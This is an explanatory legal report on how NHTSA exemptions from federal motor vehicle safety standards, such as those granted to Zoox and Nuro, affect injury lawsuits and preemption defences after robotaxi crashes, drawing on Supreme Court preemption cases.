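# Safety-standard exemptions and tort liability for harm by autonomous systems

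## Safety standards, exemptions and injury claims

A safety-standard exemption is a regulator's permission for a named company to deploy a product that does not meet a safety rule, usually for a limited time and on conditions. Self-driving vehicles are the leading current case. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), the binding United States rules on how cars must perform, and wrote most of them for cars with a human at the controls. A car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors will breach several of them, and nobody may sell it without an exemption. In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, from parts of eight standards.

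Suppose such a car turns across a bicycle lane and breaks a cyclist's leg. The cyclist sues for medical bills and lost wages, and the company replies that the federal government reviewed this design and allowed it onto the road. That reply might end the lawsuit, weaken it, strengthen it or have no effect, depending on how safety regulation and tort law interact and on exactly what the regulator permitted.

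### Regulation before the harm, compensation after it

Regulators set safety requirements in advance, and the requirements apply to everyone. Section 30112 of title 49 of the U.S. Code prohibits manufacturing for sale, selling or importing a vehicle that fails an applicable federal standard. Under section 30115, manufacturers certify their own vehicles' compliance and attach a permanent label, without government approval of each model before sale. This system is called self-certification. NHTSA checks compliance afterwards through investigations and recalls. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) reports that these investigations generally take 4 to 18 months. A recall gets the remaining cars fixed and a civil penalty goes to the government, but neither compensates a person the vehicle has injured.

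The cyclist's compensation comes from tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the harm. *Introduction to Tort Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) explains that tort law compensates, deters and sometimes punishes. It is mostly state law, and judges built most of it case by case. After an accident, a jury applies tort law's own standard of conduct to what happened. Because federal safety standards are a minimum, a jury can find a car unreasonably dangerous even if it meets all of them. Congress expected the two systems to operate together, and in section 30103 of the U.S. Code it made the recall remedies additional to people's rights under other laws.

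For self-driving cars, the overlap is only partial. Federal standards cover brakes, lamps, glass and airbags, but none yet covers the driving performance of an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does the whole driving task. NHTSA has only begun to develop what it calls the world's first performance standards of that kind. In the Zoox decision, the agency acknowledged that its authority over autonomous vehicles is limited, which Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) singled out as the most interesting part of the ruling. So if the cyclist claims that the software failed to yield, there was no federal driving standard for the company to meet or for NHTSA to waive.

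### The terms of an injury claim

Most injury claims begin with negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff (the person who sues) must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the plaintiff suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them was direct enough for a court to hold the defendant liable, which usually means that the defendant could have foreseen the harm. For example, a company could easily have foreseen a collision with a cyclist if it knew that its software misjudged the speed of bicycles at dusk and ran evening service anyway.

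In an ordinary taxi crash, the plaintiff shows that the driver was careless, and the employer pays because employers are liable for their employees' negligence on the job. A robotaxi has no driver, so the plaintiff has to show carelessness in the engineering, testing or remote supervision, or else turn to product liability.

Product liability is strict, meaning the plaintiff need not prove carelessness. According to the Congressional Research Service, the plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused the injury. The sale requirement may be an obstacle when a company builds its own robotaxis, because it sells rides and keeps the cars. Many courts have extended strict liability to companies that lease or rent out products, which gives the plaintiff a decent but uncertain counterargument.

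The defect is usually one of design. A design defect, in the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability*, is a mistake in the design that creates an undue risk which a safety device or a different design could reasonably have prevented. Courts use two tests for it, and some states, California among them, allow either:

- Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. A robotaxi that drives at full speed into a stopped fire engine fails it without much help from experts.
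- Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its advantages, judged against a feasible alternative. The cyclist might argue that an emergency brake pedal would have prevented the crash at small cost, and the company might answer that passengers stamping on pedals would cause more crashes than they prevented.

Failure to warn is a separate product claim that applies when a maker did not disclose a danger it knew about or should have known about. A maker that does not tell a fleet operator that the sensors lose range in heavy rain has failed to warn, even if the sensors are as good as any on the market.

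Three further rules determine how each side's conduct and regulatory compliance affect an injury claim. Under negligence per se, breaking a safety law can itself establish negligence if the law exists to protect that kind of person from that kind of accident. In many states, a human driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist is automatically negligent; in others, the violation is only evidence for the jury to weigh. Under the regulatory-compliance defense, a manufacturer argues that meeting a government standard, such as the federal brake test, shows or helps to show that its product was sound. In most states, compliance helps the defense but does not settle the matter. Comparative fault divides the loss according to each side's share of the blame. If a jury values the injury at $100,000 and puts 30 percent of the blame on the cyclist for riding without lights, the cyclist collects $70,000.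 Many states bar recovery altogether once the plaintiff's share reaches about half, and a few bar it for any fault.

The first two of these rules do not fit an exempt car well. The seller has not violated the standard that the regulator waived, so negligence per se is hard to argue on that standard. But the seller has not complied with the standard either, so it cannot offer compliance as a defense in the usual way.

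Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, including state tort claims. It is express when Congress writes it into a statute. Section 30103(b), for example, forbids a state to keep a vehicle standard that differs from the federal one on the same aspect of performance. Preemption is implied when federal regulation fills a whole field, when nobody could obey both laws at once, or when the state law would obstruct what Congress wanted. A savings clause preserves other law. Under Section 30103(e), for example, complying with a federal vehicle standard does not free anyone from liability at common law, the judge-made law that includes most of tort.

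The savings clause does not settle the matter in the plaintiff's favour. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 1987 Honda should have had a driver's airbag, despite the clause, because the federal standard of the time deliberately gave makers a choice of restraints. In its discussion of the case, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) notes that an express preemption clause does not rule out implied preemption. The savings clause's wording also leaves a gap, because it covers *compliance* with a standard, and an exempt car does not comply with the standard from which it is exempt.

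### Six kinds of permission

Companies, journalists and sometimes lawmakers use "exemption", "waiver" and "approval" loosely. The federal truck-safety statute, in the text at OpenJurist, limits waivers to unique events and at most three months, and deals with exemptions separately. A permission's effect depends on which duty it removes and whether it contains anything about private lawsuits, and its name is a poor guide to either.

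Zoox holds its exemption from safety standards under section 30113 of the U.S. Code. After a manufacturer applies and the public comments, the Secretary of Transportation, acting through NHTSA, may exempt its vehicles from specific standards on terms the Secretary considers appropriate. Each exempt vehicle must carry a permanent label that names or describes every standard from which it is exempt. The section's eight subsections cover findings, vehicle caps, time limits and labels, but it contains no provision on whether an injured person may sue. The exemption also does not replace state permission to operate. Funk (2026) reported in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* that Zoox could charge for rides only once it had state and local approval.

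Section 30112(b)(10) lets a manufacturer put a noncomplying vehicle on the road without an official's approval, provided it does so solely to test or evaluate the vehicle and agrees not to sell it afterwards. The manufacturer must also have been distributing certified vehicles in the United States before Congress enacted the provision in December 2015, so the established carmakers can use it and most robotaxi start-ups cannot. Start-ups have relied more on permissions for research and demonstration. The Congressional Research Service counted 347 imported vehicles with automated technologies that received an exemption for noncommercial use between 2016 and 2024, but only one exemption by July 2025 under the rules that allow commercial use.

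A non-enforcement promise is weaker than either of these. The agency leaves the rule in place but promises not to act on breaches, as the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission do in their "no-action" letters. Because the duty still applies, a plaintiff can still point to the breach. A sandbox waiver lifts specified rules for a supervised trial on real users. Liability terms vary by programme; under the European Union's AI Act, for example, participants remain liable for damage to third parties.

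Unlike safety-standard exemptions, safe harbors and immunities are usually written with lawsuits in mind. A safe harbor limits or removes liability for those who meet stated conditions. Ohio, for instance, gives businesses that keep a recognised cybersecurity programme a defense to tort claims over data breaches. Full immunity bars the claim whether or not the defendant was careful. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 gave immunity to makers of smallpox vaccine and, in a separate section, limited the liability of companies that sell anti-terrorism technology (Congressional Research Service, 2003).

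| Permission | Duty it removes | Does it mention private suits? |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from a standard (section 30113) | To meet the named standards; all others still apply | No |
| Statutory carve-out for testing (section 30112(b)(10)) | To keep noncomplying vehicles off the road, for testing or evaluation only | No |
| Non-enforcement promise | None; the agency only holds back its own penalties | Usually not |
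| Sandbox waiver | To follow the listed rules during the trial | Depends on the programme |
| Safe harbor | To pay for some or all harm, if the company meets the conditions | Usually; some cover only government penalties |
| Full immunity | To pay for the harm; safety rules may still apply | Yes |

Since 2015, section 30114 of the U.S. Code has let small manufacturers build up to 325 replica cars a year, copies of models at least 25 years old, without meeting the standards for new vehicles. The company that licenses the old design to the replica maker "shall incur no liability to any person" for granting the license, under any federal or state law, but the replica maker gets no such protection. A plaintiff's lawyer will argue that Congress knew how to bar a lawsuit and left any such words out of section 30113, the general exemption. That argument is fair but not decisive, because Congress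 first wrote the general exemption in 1968, and omitting immunity then need not mean what it would have meant in 2015.

The law could change. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has asked for a voluntary pilot program for autonomous vehicles with "preemptive authority to avoid a patchwork of State laws", in a letter that the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) quoted in July. Whether that authority would preempt injury claims, or only state licensing and vehicle rules, would depend on how Congress drafted it.

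### Three possible answers

The company will argue that the exemption protects it. The broader argument is that federal law preempts the claim, because a jury that held the company liable for the missing brake pedal would be overruling NHTSA's decision to allow a car without one. The narrower argument is that the claim can proceed, but the jury should hear that a federal agency found the car at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard.

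The cyclist will argue that the exemption exposes the company to liability because it is an official record that the car lacks equipment federal rules require on almost every other car. A label on the vehicle shows this too. If the company also broke a condition of the exemption, the cyclist can cite that violation.

On another view, the exemption leaves the cyclist's claim unchanged, because it lifted a federal ban on sale and has no bearing on the state-law duty of care the cyclist is suing over. The wording of section 30113 makes this the natural starting point, but a lawyer must also consider *Geier*.

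The cyclist can claim both that the car should have had a brake pedal and that its software failed to yield. Preemption may bar the first claim, because NHTSA allowed the car to be built without a pedal. The second does not involve any standard that NHTSA waived, so it could still succeed.

The questions therefore have to be asked claim by claim, and they have an order, because a claim that federal law displaces is over whatever the evidence on the rest:

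1. What did the regulator waive, for which vehicles and dates and on what conditions, and what did it find about safety?
2. Does federal law displace this particular claim, expressly or by conflict?
3. How have courts answered the same question for other products sold under an exemption, medical devices above all?
4. If the claim survives, which side can use the exemption as evidence, and what does it prove?
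5. How have lawsuits over automated driving crashes turned out so far?
6. On the facts of the crash, what caused the injury, and how does the fault divide?
7. Does the analysis hold for other autonomous systems, such as AI agents on trial in a sandbox?
8. When lawmakers write a new exemption or safe harbor, should it limit liability at all?

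## What an exemption waives and what the regulator finds

The cyclist's lawyer starts with the exemption. For a robotaxi in paid service, this is a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of rules and decisions. For a vehicle trial, it is usually a letter from NHTSA to the company, though a carmaker testing its own prototypes may have no document. The lawyer needs to know which requirements NHTSA lifted, for which cars and dates, and what the agency had to decide about safety before lifting them. Much of that depends on which section of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act (the Safety Act) the company used.

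### Three routes for a noncomplying vehicle

A company that wants to charge for rides needs an exemption under section 30113, which NHTSA administers under Part 555 of its regulations and calls a General Exemption. NHTSA must publish the application, invite public comment and publish its decision. It must find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and with the Safety Act. The application must also meet at least one of four grounds, which NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists:

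- Complying with the standard would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a low-emission vehicle, without unreasonably lowering that vehicle's safety.
- Complying would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply.

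A company will want to tell a jury that a federal agency found its car as safe as a compliant one, but only the last ground fully supports that claim. A hardship exemption involves no finding of equal safety. The low-emission ground allows a car to be less safe, as long as the reduction is not unreasonable. Even the last ground concerns overall safety, so a car can be less safe in one respect if it makes up for it in another.

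Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer exempted on any of the last three grounds may sell no more than 2,500 exempt vehicles in any 12-month period, and the exemption lasts at most two years before renewal. Hardship exemptions can last three years, but only manufacturers that built 10,000 vehicles or fewer in their latest production year are eligible.

Section 30114(a) lets NHTSA exempt a vehicle for research, investigations, demonstrations, training, competitive racing events, show or display, on the terms the agency decides are necessary. The section requires neither a finding that the vehicle is as safe as a compliant one nor public comment. NHTSA usually asks the applicant some questions and then decides by letter. Until April 2025 the agency granted these Special Exemptions only to imported vehicles, because its regulations for the section covered only imports, but it now accepts American-built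 vehicles too. NHTSA had exempted 347 imported vehicles with automated driving systems by the end of 2024, and the total passed 460 in 2025.

Section 30112(b)(10), the test-vehicle clause for established carmakers, applies without any decision or finding by NHTSA. A carmaker relying on the clause must show in court that it meets the conditions on past sales, testing and resale. If the plaintiff shows that the car was carrying paying passengers, the clause does not apply, and the company has put a noncomplying vehicle on the road without permission.

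### Zoox, from self-certification to exemption

Zoox's robotaxis have been on the road under three different legal arrangements. In July 2022, Zoox announced that it had certified its vehicle as meeting every applicable federal standard, although the vehicle had no controls for a human driver. In September, NHTSA (2022) sent Zoox a Special Order, a formal demand for information, asking for the basis of the certification. Zoox replied that it would own and operate the fleet and keep every vehicle under its direct control. NHTSA opened an investigation covering 64 vehicles in March 2023, inspected two of them, and gave Zoox a report in December 2024 listing multiple apparent noncompliances. These included the lack of a brake pedal and rearview mirrors (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

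In a request to NHTSA in June 2025, Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith under a reasonable reading of the standards. It acknowledged the agency's position that a vehicle needs hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors even if only software can drive it. NHTSA granted Zoox a demonstration exemption on August 4, 2025, and closed the investigation the same day. In its closing summary, NHTSA (2025) gave the exemption as the reason and made no final finding that Zoox had broken the law. Someone injured by a Zoox vehicle in 2024 can therefore cite apparent noncompliances in a federal inspection report, but not a ruling that Zoox broke the law.

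Most of the 28 conditions in the exemption letter of August 2025 are about driving. NHTSA (2025) barred Zoox from keeping fares and confined the vehicles to mapped areas in Foster City, San Francisco and Clark County, Nevada, with speed limits of 40, 25 and 45 miles per hour respectively. The vehicles could not run in heavy rain, snow, fog or smoke, or in steady winds above 25 miles per hour. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty whenever they ran, ready to stop any of them. Zoox could operate no more than 50 at a time until it had reported a full month of data and met the agency to discuss it.

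The letter also required Zoox to keep records that may be useful to an injured person. Zoox had to report a crash or an injury within one business day and send video of the whole event as soon as practicable. Every month it had to report software failures, unplanned help from remote staff, lost connections longer than 15 seconds, and hard braking. Zoox had to keep video of the events in the monthly reports for only four months, so a lawyer who asks for it later may find that Zoox has deleted it. The vehicles had to carry a notice of their exemption from federal standards inside and outside, and Zoox had to tell passengers about the exemption before they boarded. Zoox also had to cover or remove any statement that the vehicles complied with those standards.

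NHTSA made compliance with all federal, state and local laws a condition of the permission, and added that nothing in the letter should be construed as affecting any laws other than those it expressly covered. A plaintiff will quote that statement if the company argues preemption. A lawyer should look for similar wording in any later exemption.

Zoox applied for a commercial exemption on August 22, 2025, less than three weeks after it received the demonstration letter. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), the company relied on the equal-overall-safety ground and asked for two years and up to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA invited comments in March 2026 and received 120. It announced the grant on July 30 and published it the next day at volume 91, page 48494, of the Federal Register. The exemption runs from July 31, 2026, through July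 31, 2028, and waives parts of eight standards:

- FMVSS 103, windshield defrosting and defogging
- FMVSS 104, windshield wiping and washing
- FMVSS 108, lamps and reflective devices
- FMVSS 111, rear visibility
- FMVSS 135, brake systems
- FMVSS 201, occupant protection in interior impact
- FMVSS 205, glazing materials
- FMVSS 208, occupant crash protection

Zoox's waiver of "occupant crash protection" probably covers sun visors and warning labels, and is very unlikely to let Zoox leave out the airbags. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced plans to update FMVSS 201 and 208 for automated vehicles, and that update concerns the same visors and labels. Because a standard's title can mislead, a lawyer should go by the numbered paragraph that NHTSA waived. The rest of the standard still applies.

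NHTSA used to attach terms to a General Exemption only occasionally, and those terms stayed fixed for the life of the vehicles. Zoox's exemption instead has a permanent condition that makes its vehicles subject to an Operational Authorization. This separate document contains the detailed operating terms, and NHTSA can replace it when the software improves or a problem appears. NHTSA explains that a service might start in a small area at low speed and expand later, so one fixed set of terms would not suit it as it changes. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's summary, lists the main conditions on Zoox: trained remote assistants at all times, no driving in bad weather, monthly and incident reports, and a way to order every vehicle off the road if the agency identifies an imminent safety risk. The insurance publication Carrier Management (2026) adds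 that the remote operators must be in the United States and that Zoox cannot sell the vehicles to the public.

In a lawsuit, the lawyer therefore needs both the Federal Register notice and the Operational Authorization in force on the day of the crash. If the crash happened after dark in September and NHTSA first allowed night service in October, the later authorization does not help the company.

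The date also determines whether there was an exemption. A Zoox car that hit someone in June 2025 was running on the company's own certification. In June 2026, it would have been a demonstration vehicle, subject to the conditions in the letter. After July 31, 2026, it could be in commercial service under the new grant, but the lawyer should still check whether the grant covers the individual vehicle. Until July 2026, a General Exemption could not cover vehicles built before it took effect. NHTSA then changed the rule to give its Administrator discretion to include them.

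### What the equal-safety finding compares

NHTSA's decision on Nuro, a delivery-robot company, best shows how the agency reaches a finding of equal safety. Nuro wanted to deploy the R2X, an electric vehicle with a top speed of 25 miles per hour and no seats or driving controls. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) waived the requirements that the vehicle have mirrors, have a windshield of approved glass, and switch off the backup-camera image soon after leaving reverse. This was the first General Exemption for a vehicle with an automated driving system.

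NHTSA compared an R2X that met all the rules with a nearly identical one that lacked the three items. It asked whether each missing item would have made the vehicle safer. Mirrors help a human driver see, but the software sees through cameras and sensors, and a mirror that sticks out may hit a pedestrian. Approved glass protects people inside, but the R2X carried only cargo. The camera rule prevents driver distraction, but the R2X had no driver. The agency concluded that the exempt R2X was at least as safe as the compliant one.

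Both vehicles in this comparison had the same driving software, so a flaw in it, such as poor detection of cyclists, could not affect the result. NHTSA noted that it had no standard for the driving ability of an automated driving system and no basis to believe that Nuro's posed an unreasonable risk, which is a much weaker statement than a finding that the software drives safely.

The same reasoning explains a passage in the Zoox grant that Axios quotes. NHTSA stated that there are no performance requirements for an automated driving system that replaces a human driver, and that it has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when it decides on an exemption. The legal test is whether the exempt car is as safe as a car that meets the standards. A company can put its driving software in an ordinary certified car with a steering wheel and pedals, as Waymo does, without asking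 NHTSA for an exemption. If the agency demanded better driving from Zoox, it would hold an exempt car to a requirement that compliant cars don't have to meet.

NHTSA can compare the stopping distance of a Zoox vehicle with that of a car with a brake pedal, but it has no standard for whether the software decides to brake when a cyclist appears. In an interview that Carrier Management quotes, NHTSA Administrator Jonathan Morrison was confident that the vehicle's systems exceeded the performance of a compliant vehicle, but he still wanted to be sure that the software would drive it properly.

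NHTSA reviewed Zoox's software, but it could not find that the software met a federal safety level because none existed. Zoox's application described the automated driving system, and the agency asked for more information about it before inviting comments. NHTSA also had to consider the public interest, which is broad enough to include how the cars drive, and it set some conditions, such as the ban on bad-weather driving, because of how they drive. Zoox could fairly point to this review, and doing so may help it with a jury. But until NHTSA finishes the driving standards it is developing, the strongest support the company can draw from an exemption is a finding about equipment.

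### Tesla's Cybercab, with no exemption

Tesla's Cybercab also lacks a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, but Tesla did not apply for an exemption. It certified that the car meets all applicable standards and began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates in its opening summary that about 1,000 vehicles are affected. The agency is asking, among other things, whether Tesla certified the car by deciding that some standards do not apply to it.

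On September 10, NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order with 21 requests that the company had to answer under oath. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) puts the amount at stake at $139 million. The most awkward request concerns FMVSS 135, which requires that a driver be able to operate the service brakes with a foot control. According to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), the agency also asked whether Tesla used temporary controls to certify the car. If Tesla did and then removed them, it may have broken a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until October 30. It answered but marked the whole response confidential, so in early November the public still did not know how Tesla justifies its certification.

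A month before the launch, Rob Grant, a former executive at several self-driving companies, told Axios that the Zoox decision would help Tesla certify its own car, since NHTSA had now stated on the record that driving performance is not central to meeting the standards. He seems to be right about the driving software, but his argument does not help Tesla with the brake pedal. NHTSA exempted Zoox from part of FMVSS 135 because it considers that the standard applies to a car without a driver.

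NHTSA has already proposed dropping that standard's brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only software can drive (Stan 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). It has proposed or planned changes to seven of the eight standards in the Zoox exemption, all except the one on glazing. Once the changes are final, a car without pedals could comply, and companies may no longer need exemptions. But when NHTSA opened the Tesla investigation, it stated that the existing standards stay in force until then. A later change would not ordinarily excuse a car that violated the standard when Tesla built it.

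Someone injured by a Cybercab is therefore in a different position from someone injured by a Zoox vehicle. Tesla cannot show the jury a federal finding that its car is as safe as a compliant one, because NHTSA has made no such finding. If NHTSA decides that the car violates FMVSS 135, the plaintiff can rely on that violation. If the agency accepts Tesla's certification, Tesla has complied with the standards like any other carmaker.

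### Matching the defect to the rule

A complaint about a robotaxi crash usually alleges several defects. The lawyer should check each one separately for a federal rule that covers it.

Some defects involve a requirement that NHTSA waived. If the cyclist claims that the car should have had a brake pedal, the exemption and the finding of equal safety both bear directly on the claim, and the company's preemption argument is strongest.

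Other defects fall under a standard that is still in force. FMVSS 126, on electronic stability control, is not one of the eight standards covered by the Zoox exemption. If the car skidded because its stability control did not meet that standard, Zoox has broken a federal rule, and the exemption does not excuse the violation.

Most claims about the driving itself fall under no federal safety standard. These claims depend on ordinary tort law, because the company has no federal finding in its favor and the plaintiff has no violation to point to. The Safety Act still requires a recall for a safety defect, even where no standard exists. Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* mentions a recent Zoox software recall over how its vehicles handled heavy smoke, which none of the eight standards covers.

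The lawyer should then check the exemption's operating conditions, which can matter even when nothing was wrong with the design. If the car was driving in heavy rain and NHTSA had forbidden that, the company violated a term of its exemption.

| What the plaintiff alleges | Zoox, under the 2026 exemption | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| No brake pedal | NHTSA waived the requirement (FMVSS 135) | Requirement in force; NHTSA is investigating whether the car meets it |
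| No mirrors | NHTSA waived the requirement (FMVSS 111) | Requirement in force; under the same investigation |
| Stability control did not work properly | Standard in force (FMVSS 126) | Standard in force (FMVSS 126) |
| Software did not yield to a cyclist | No standard | No standard |
| Car was driving in bad weather | Possible breach of a condition | No exemption, so no such condition |

Some alleged defects are hard to match to a waived standard. A plaintiff may argue that a passenger could have avoided the crash if the car had had a steering wheel, but none of the eight standards is about steering. FMVSS 108 involves the steering wheel because it requires turn signals to cancel when the wheel rotates. A waiver of that requirement is about lamps, and NHTSA did not necessarily decide whether passengers should be able to steer. The plaintiff can therefore argue that the claim falls under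 no standard, even though the purpose of the exemption was to allow a car without a driver.

Cameras raise a more common problem. Suppose a camera has a blind spot, and the car changes lanes into a cyclist whom a mirror would have shown to a human driver. The company will say the claim is about the missing mirrors, whose absence NHTSA allowed, while the plaintiff will say it is about a badly placed camera, which no standard covers. The plaintiff has the better argument if the Nuro reasoning applies, because NHTSA treated mirrors as unnecessary there on the assumption that the cameras and sensors could detect what was around the vehicle. The plaintiff can accept the waiver and still argue that this vehicle's cameras and sensors could not detect the cyclist. The plaintiff's lawyer should therefore base the complaint on the camera's position and what the software detected, and leave out the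 mirrors.

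## Whether federal law blocks the claim

A company that wins on preemption pays nothing on that claim, however badly it designed the car, so it usually raises the point early, in a motion asking the judge to throw the claim out before a jury hears it. The company has the burden of showing, for each claim, that federal law displaces state law. The judge looks first at section 30103 and then at whether a verdict for the cyclist would conflict with an NHTSA decision.

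### The text of section 30103

49 U.S.C. § 30103(b) bars states from setting a standard that differs from a federal one "applicable to the same aspect of performance." California could not, for instance, require shorter stopping distances than the federal brake standard, FMVSS 135, does.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a "standard" in subsection (b) does not include a duty that a jury enforces under common law. A verdict can have much the same effect as a state regulation, because a manufacturer that keeps losing lawsuits over one feature will change it. But the Court relied on subsection (e), under which compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". It reasoned that Congress must have expected some common-law suits to survive, and that few would if every design verdict counted as a forbidden state standard.

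The company will read "compliance" in subsection (e) literally and argue that Congress preserved lawsuits against manufacturers that comply but wrote nothing about manufacturers that NHTSA has excused. It will add that Congress knew how to write more broadly, since the savings clause in the Federal Boat Safety Act of 1971 covers compliance with standards, regulations or orders, and an exemption looks a lot like an order. The company will also argue that if subsection (e) does not protect the cyclist, the reason for keeping verdicts out of subsection (b) no longer applies, and (b) bars the claim about the brake pedal.

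The cyclist's lawyer can answer that subsection (e), which takes a defense away from manufacturers that comply, does not give one to manufacturers that don't, and that Congress had no evident reason to treat the second group better. The lawyer can also argue that the word "standard" in subsection (b) should mean the same thing whichever car was in the crash. Even if a verdict did count as a state standard, FMVSS 135 itself requires a brake pedal, and subsection (b) lets states enforce identical standards. The company would reply that the federal standard for its vehicles is FMVSS 135 without the waived part, so a state duty to fit a pedal is not identical to it.

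The cyclist should win this argument, but that would defeat only the company's express preemption defense. The company can still argue implied conflict preemption, and the Court held in *Geier* that the savings clause places no special burden on a company making that argument.

### Five Supreme Court cases on conflict

In 1992, Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in Washington, D.C. She was wearing both her belts, but the car had no airbag, and she sued over the lack of one. The federal standard for 1987 cars, FMVSS 208, required manufacturers to put passive restraints (devices such as airbags or automatic belts, which need no action by the occupant) in only a fraction of those cars, and let manufacturers choose the device. The Department of Transportation chose this approach because airbags were expensive, drivers in the 1970s had objected to cars that would not start until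 everyone buckled up, and a mix of devices would show which ones worked. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a state-law duty to fit airbags in all such cars would have prevented the mix the department wanted.

In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court considered whether a federal decision not to regulate could also block a state tort claim. Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat and was killed by its propeller. Her husband sued the engine manufacturer for not fitting a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had studied guards and decided in 1990 not to require them, because the accident data did not justify a national rule and no single guard suited every boat. The Court unanimously let the suit go ahead, because the Coast Guard had not concluded that boats were better off without guards, and leaving a matter unregulated is consistent with letting state law deal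 with it.

*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) involved an agency's approval of a particular product. Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinician injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan in a way that let it reach an artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug's label, which warned of the danger but did not rule out that method of injection. Wyeth, the manufacturer, argued that it could not both keep the approved label and comply with a Vermont verdict requiring a stronger warning. The Court disagreed, six to three, because FDA rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning before the agency approved the change, and Wyeth had no clear evidence that the agency would have refused. The Court also found that the suit did not obstruct Congress's purposes, since Congress had known about drug lawsuits for decades and had never enacted a preemption clause for prescription drugs.

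The case closest to the cyclist's is *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), because it concerned the same standard as *Geier* and a choice the standard gave manufacturers. Thanh Williamson was sitting in an inner rear seat of a 1993 Mazda minivan when another vehicle hit it head-on. Her seat had only a lap belt, and she died. Her husband and daughter, who wore lap-and-shoulder belts, survived. FMVSS 208 allowed either type of belt in her seat. Every justice who took part agreed that the family could sue. The department had left the choice open because it did not think shoulder belts in inner seats were worth the cost, and it was not seeking a variety of belts on the road. The Court reasoned that if a judgment about cost were enough to block lawsuits, almost every federal minimum would become a maximum.

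In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), more than 500 patients claimed that Merck had failed to warn them that its osteoporosis drug Fosamax could cause unusual fractures of the thigh bone. Merck argued that federal law blocked the claims because the FDA had rejected a warning it proposed. The Supreme Court ruled that a judge, not a jury, decides whether federal law blocks such a claim. Merck had to show that it had fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning that state law required, and that the FDA had then told Merck it would not approve that warning. Congress also had to have authorized the FDA to take that action with the force of law. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Merck had met these requirements.

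After *Geier*, a federal agency's permission for a design protects a company from liability only if the agency wanted manufacturers to be free to use that design, for a reason that a verdict would defeat. The same standard, FMVSS 208, produced opposite results in *Geier* and *Williamson* because the department had different reasons for leaving the choice open.

### The exemption as a federal choice

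Zoox has a better argument than Mazda had. FMVSS 208 gave the whole industry a choice without a review of any particular minivan, whereas NHTSA examined Zoox's vehicle and could grant the exemption only after public comment and a finding of equal overall safety. The exemption is a formal decision under authority from Congress, the kind of agency action that counted in *Albrecht*.

The exemption's purpose also supports the company. Zoox applied because it wanted to sell rides in a car without human controls. If one jury can find the car defective because it has no brake pedal, another can do the same after every crash in which a pedal might have helped. The company would have to install the pedal or pay damages each time, and the exemption would be worth very little. *Geier* supports this argument because the Court treated a damages award as a duty to change the design, even though Honda could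 have paid and kept its design.

NHTSA's reasons may also show that it thought leaving the equipment off made the vehicle safer. When it exempted Nuro's delivery vehicle, it considered the risk that protruding mirrors might injure a pedestrian. A jury that held Nuro liable for leaving mirrors off would be requiring equipment that the agency thought could hurt people. That conflict comes close to the one in *Geier*, and it gives a company its best argument that federal law blocks the claim.

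### The exemption as a permission

The cyclist's lawyer first points out that NHTSA allowed, but did not require, Zoox to leave out the pedal. Zoox could install one and still comply with federal law, so it can obey both NHTSA and a jury. The finding that the car is at least as safe as a compliant one sets a minimum, and state law often requires more than a federal minimum.

The lawyer will then cite *Williamson*. In *Geier*, the department phased in restraints because it wanted a mix of them on the road. An exemption under section 30113 is temporary and covers a limited number of vehicles, and the statute sets no target for how many cars should lack pedals. NHTSA may have concluded that a pedal is useless in a car that nobody drives. That would explain why the agency did not require one, but it would not show a federal interest in keeping pedals out.

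The ground for the exemption also matters. NHTSA grants a hardship exemption because of a manufacturer's finances, without deciding that the design is good. Preemption on that basis would make injured people pay for the company's financial trouble, and nothing in the statute shows that Congress intended this.

A demonstration exemption under section 30114 gives the company even less basis for arguing that federal law blocks the claim. NHTSA makes no finding of equal safety when it grants one and, in Zoox's case, disclaimed any effect on other laws. A company could hardly argue that a state injury suit conflicts with an exemption granted on those terms.

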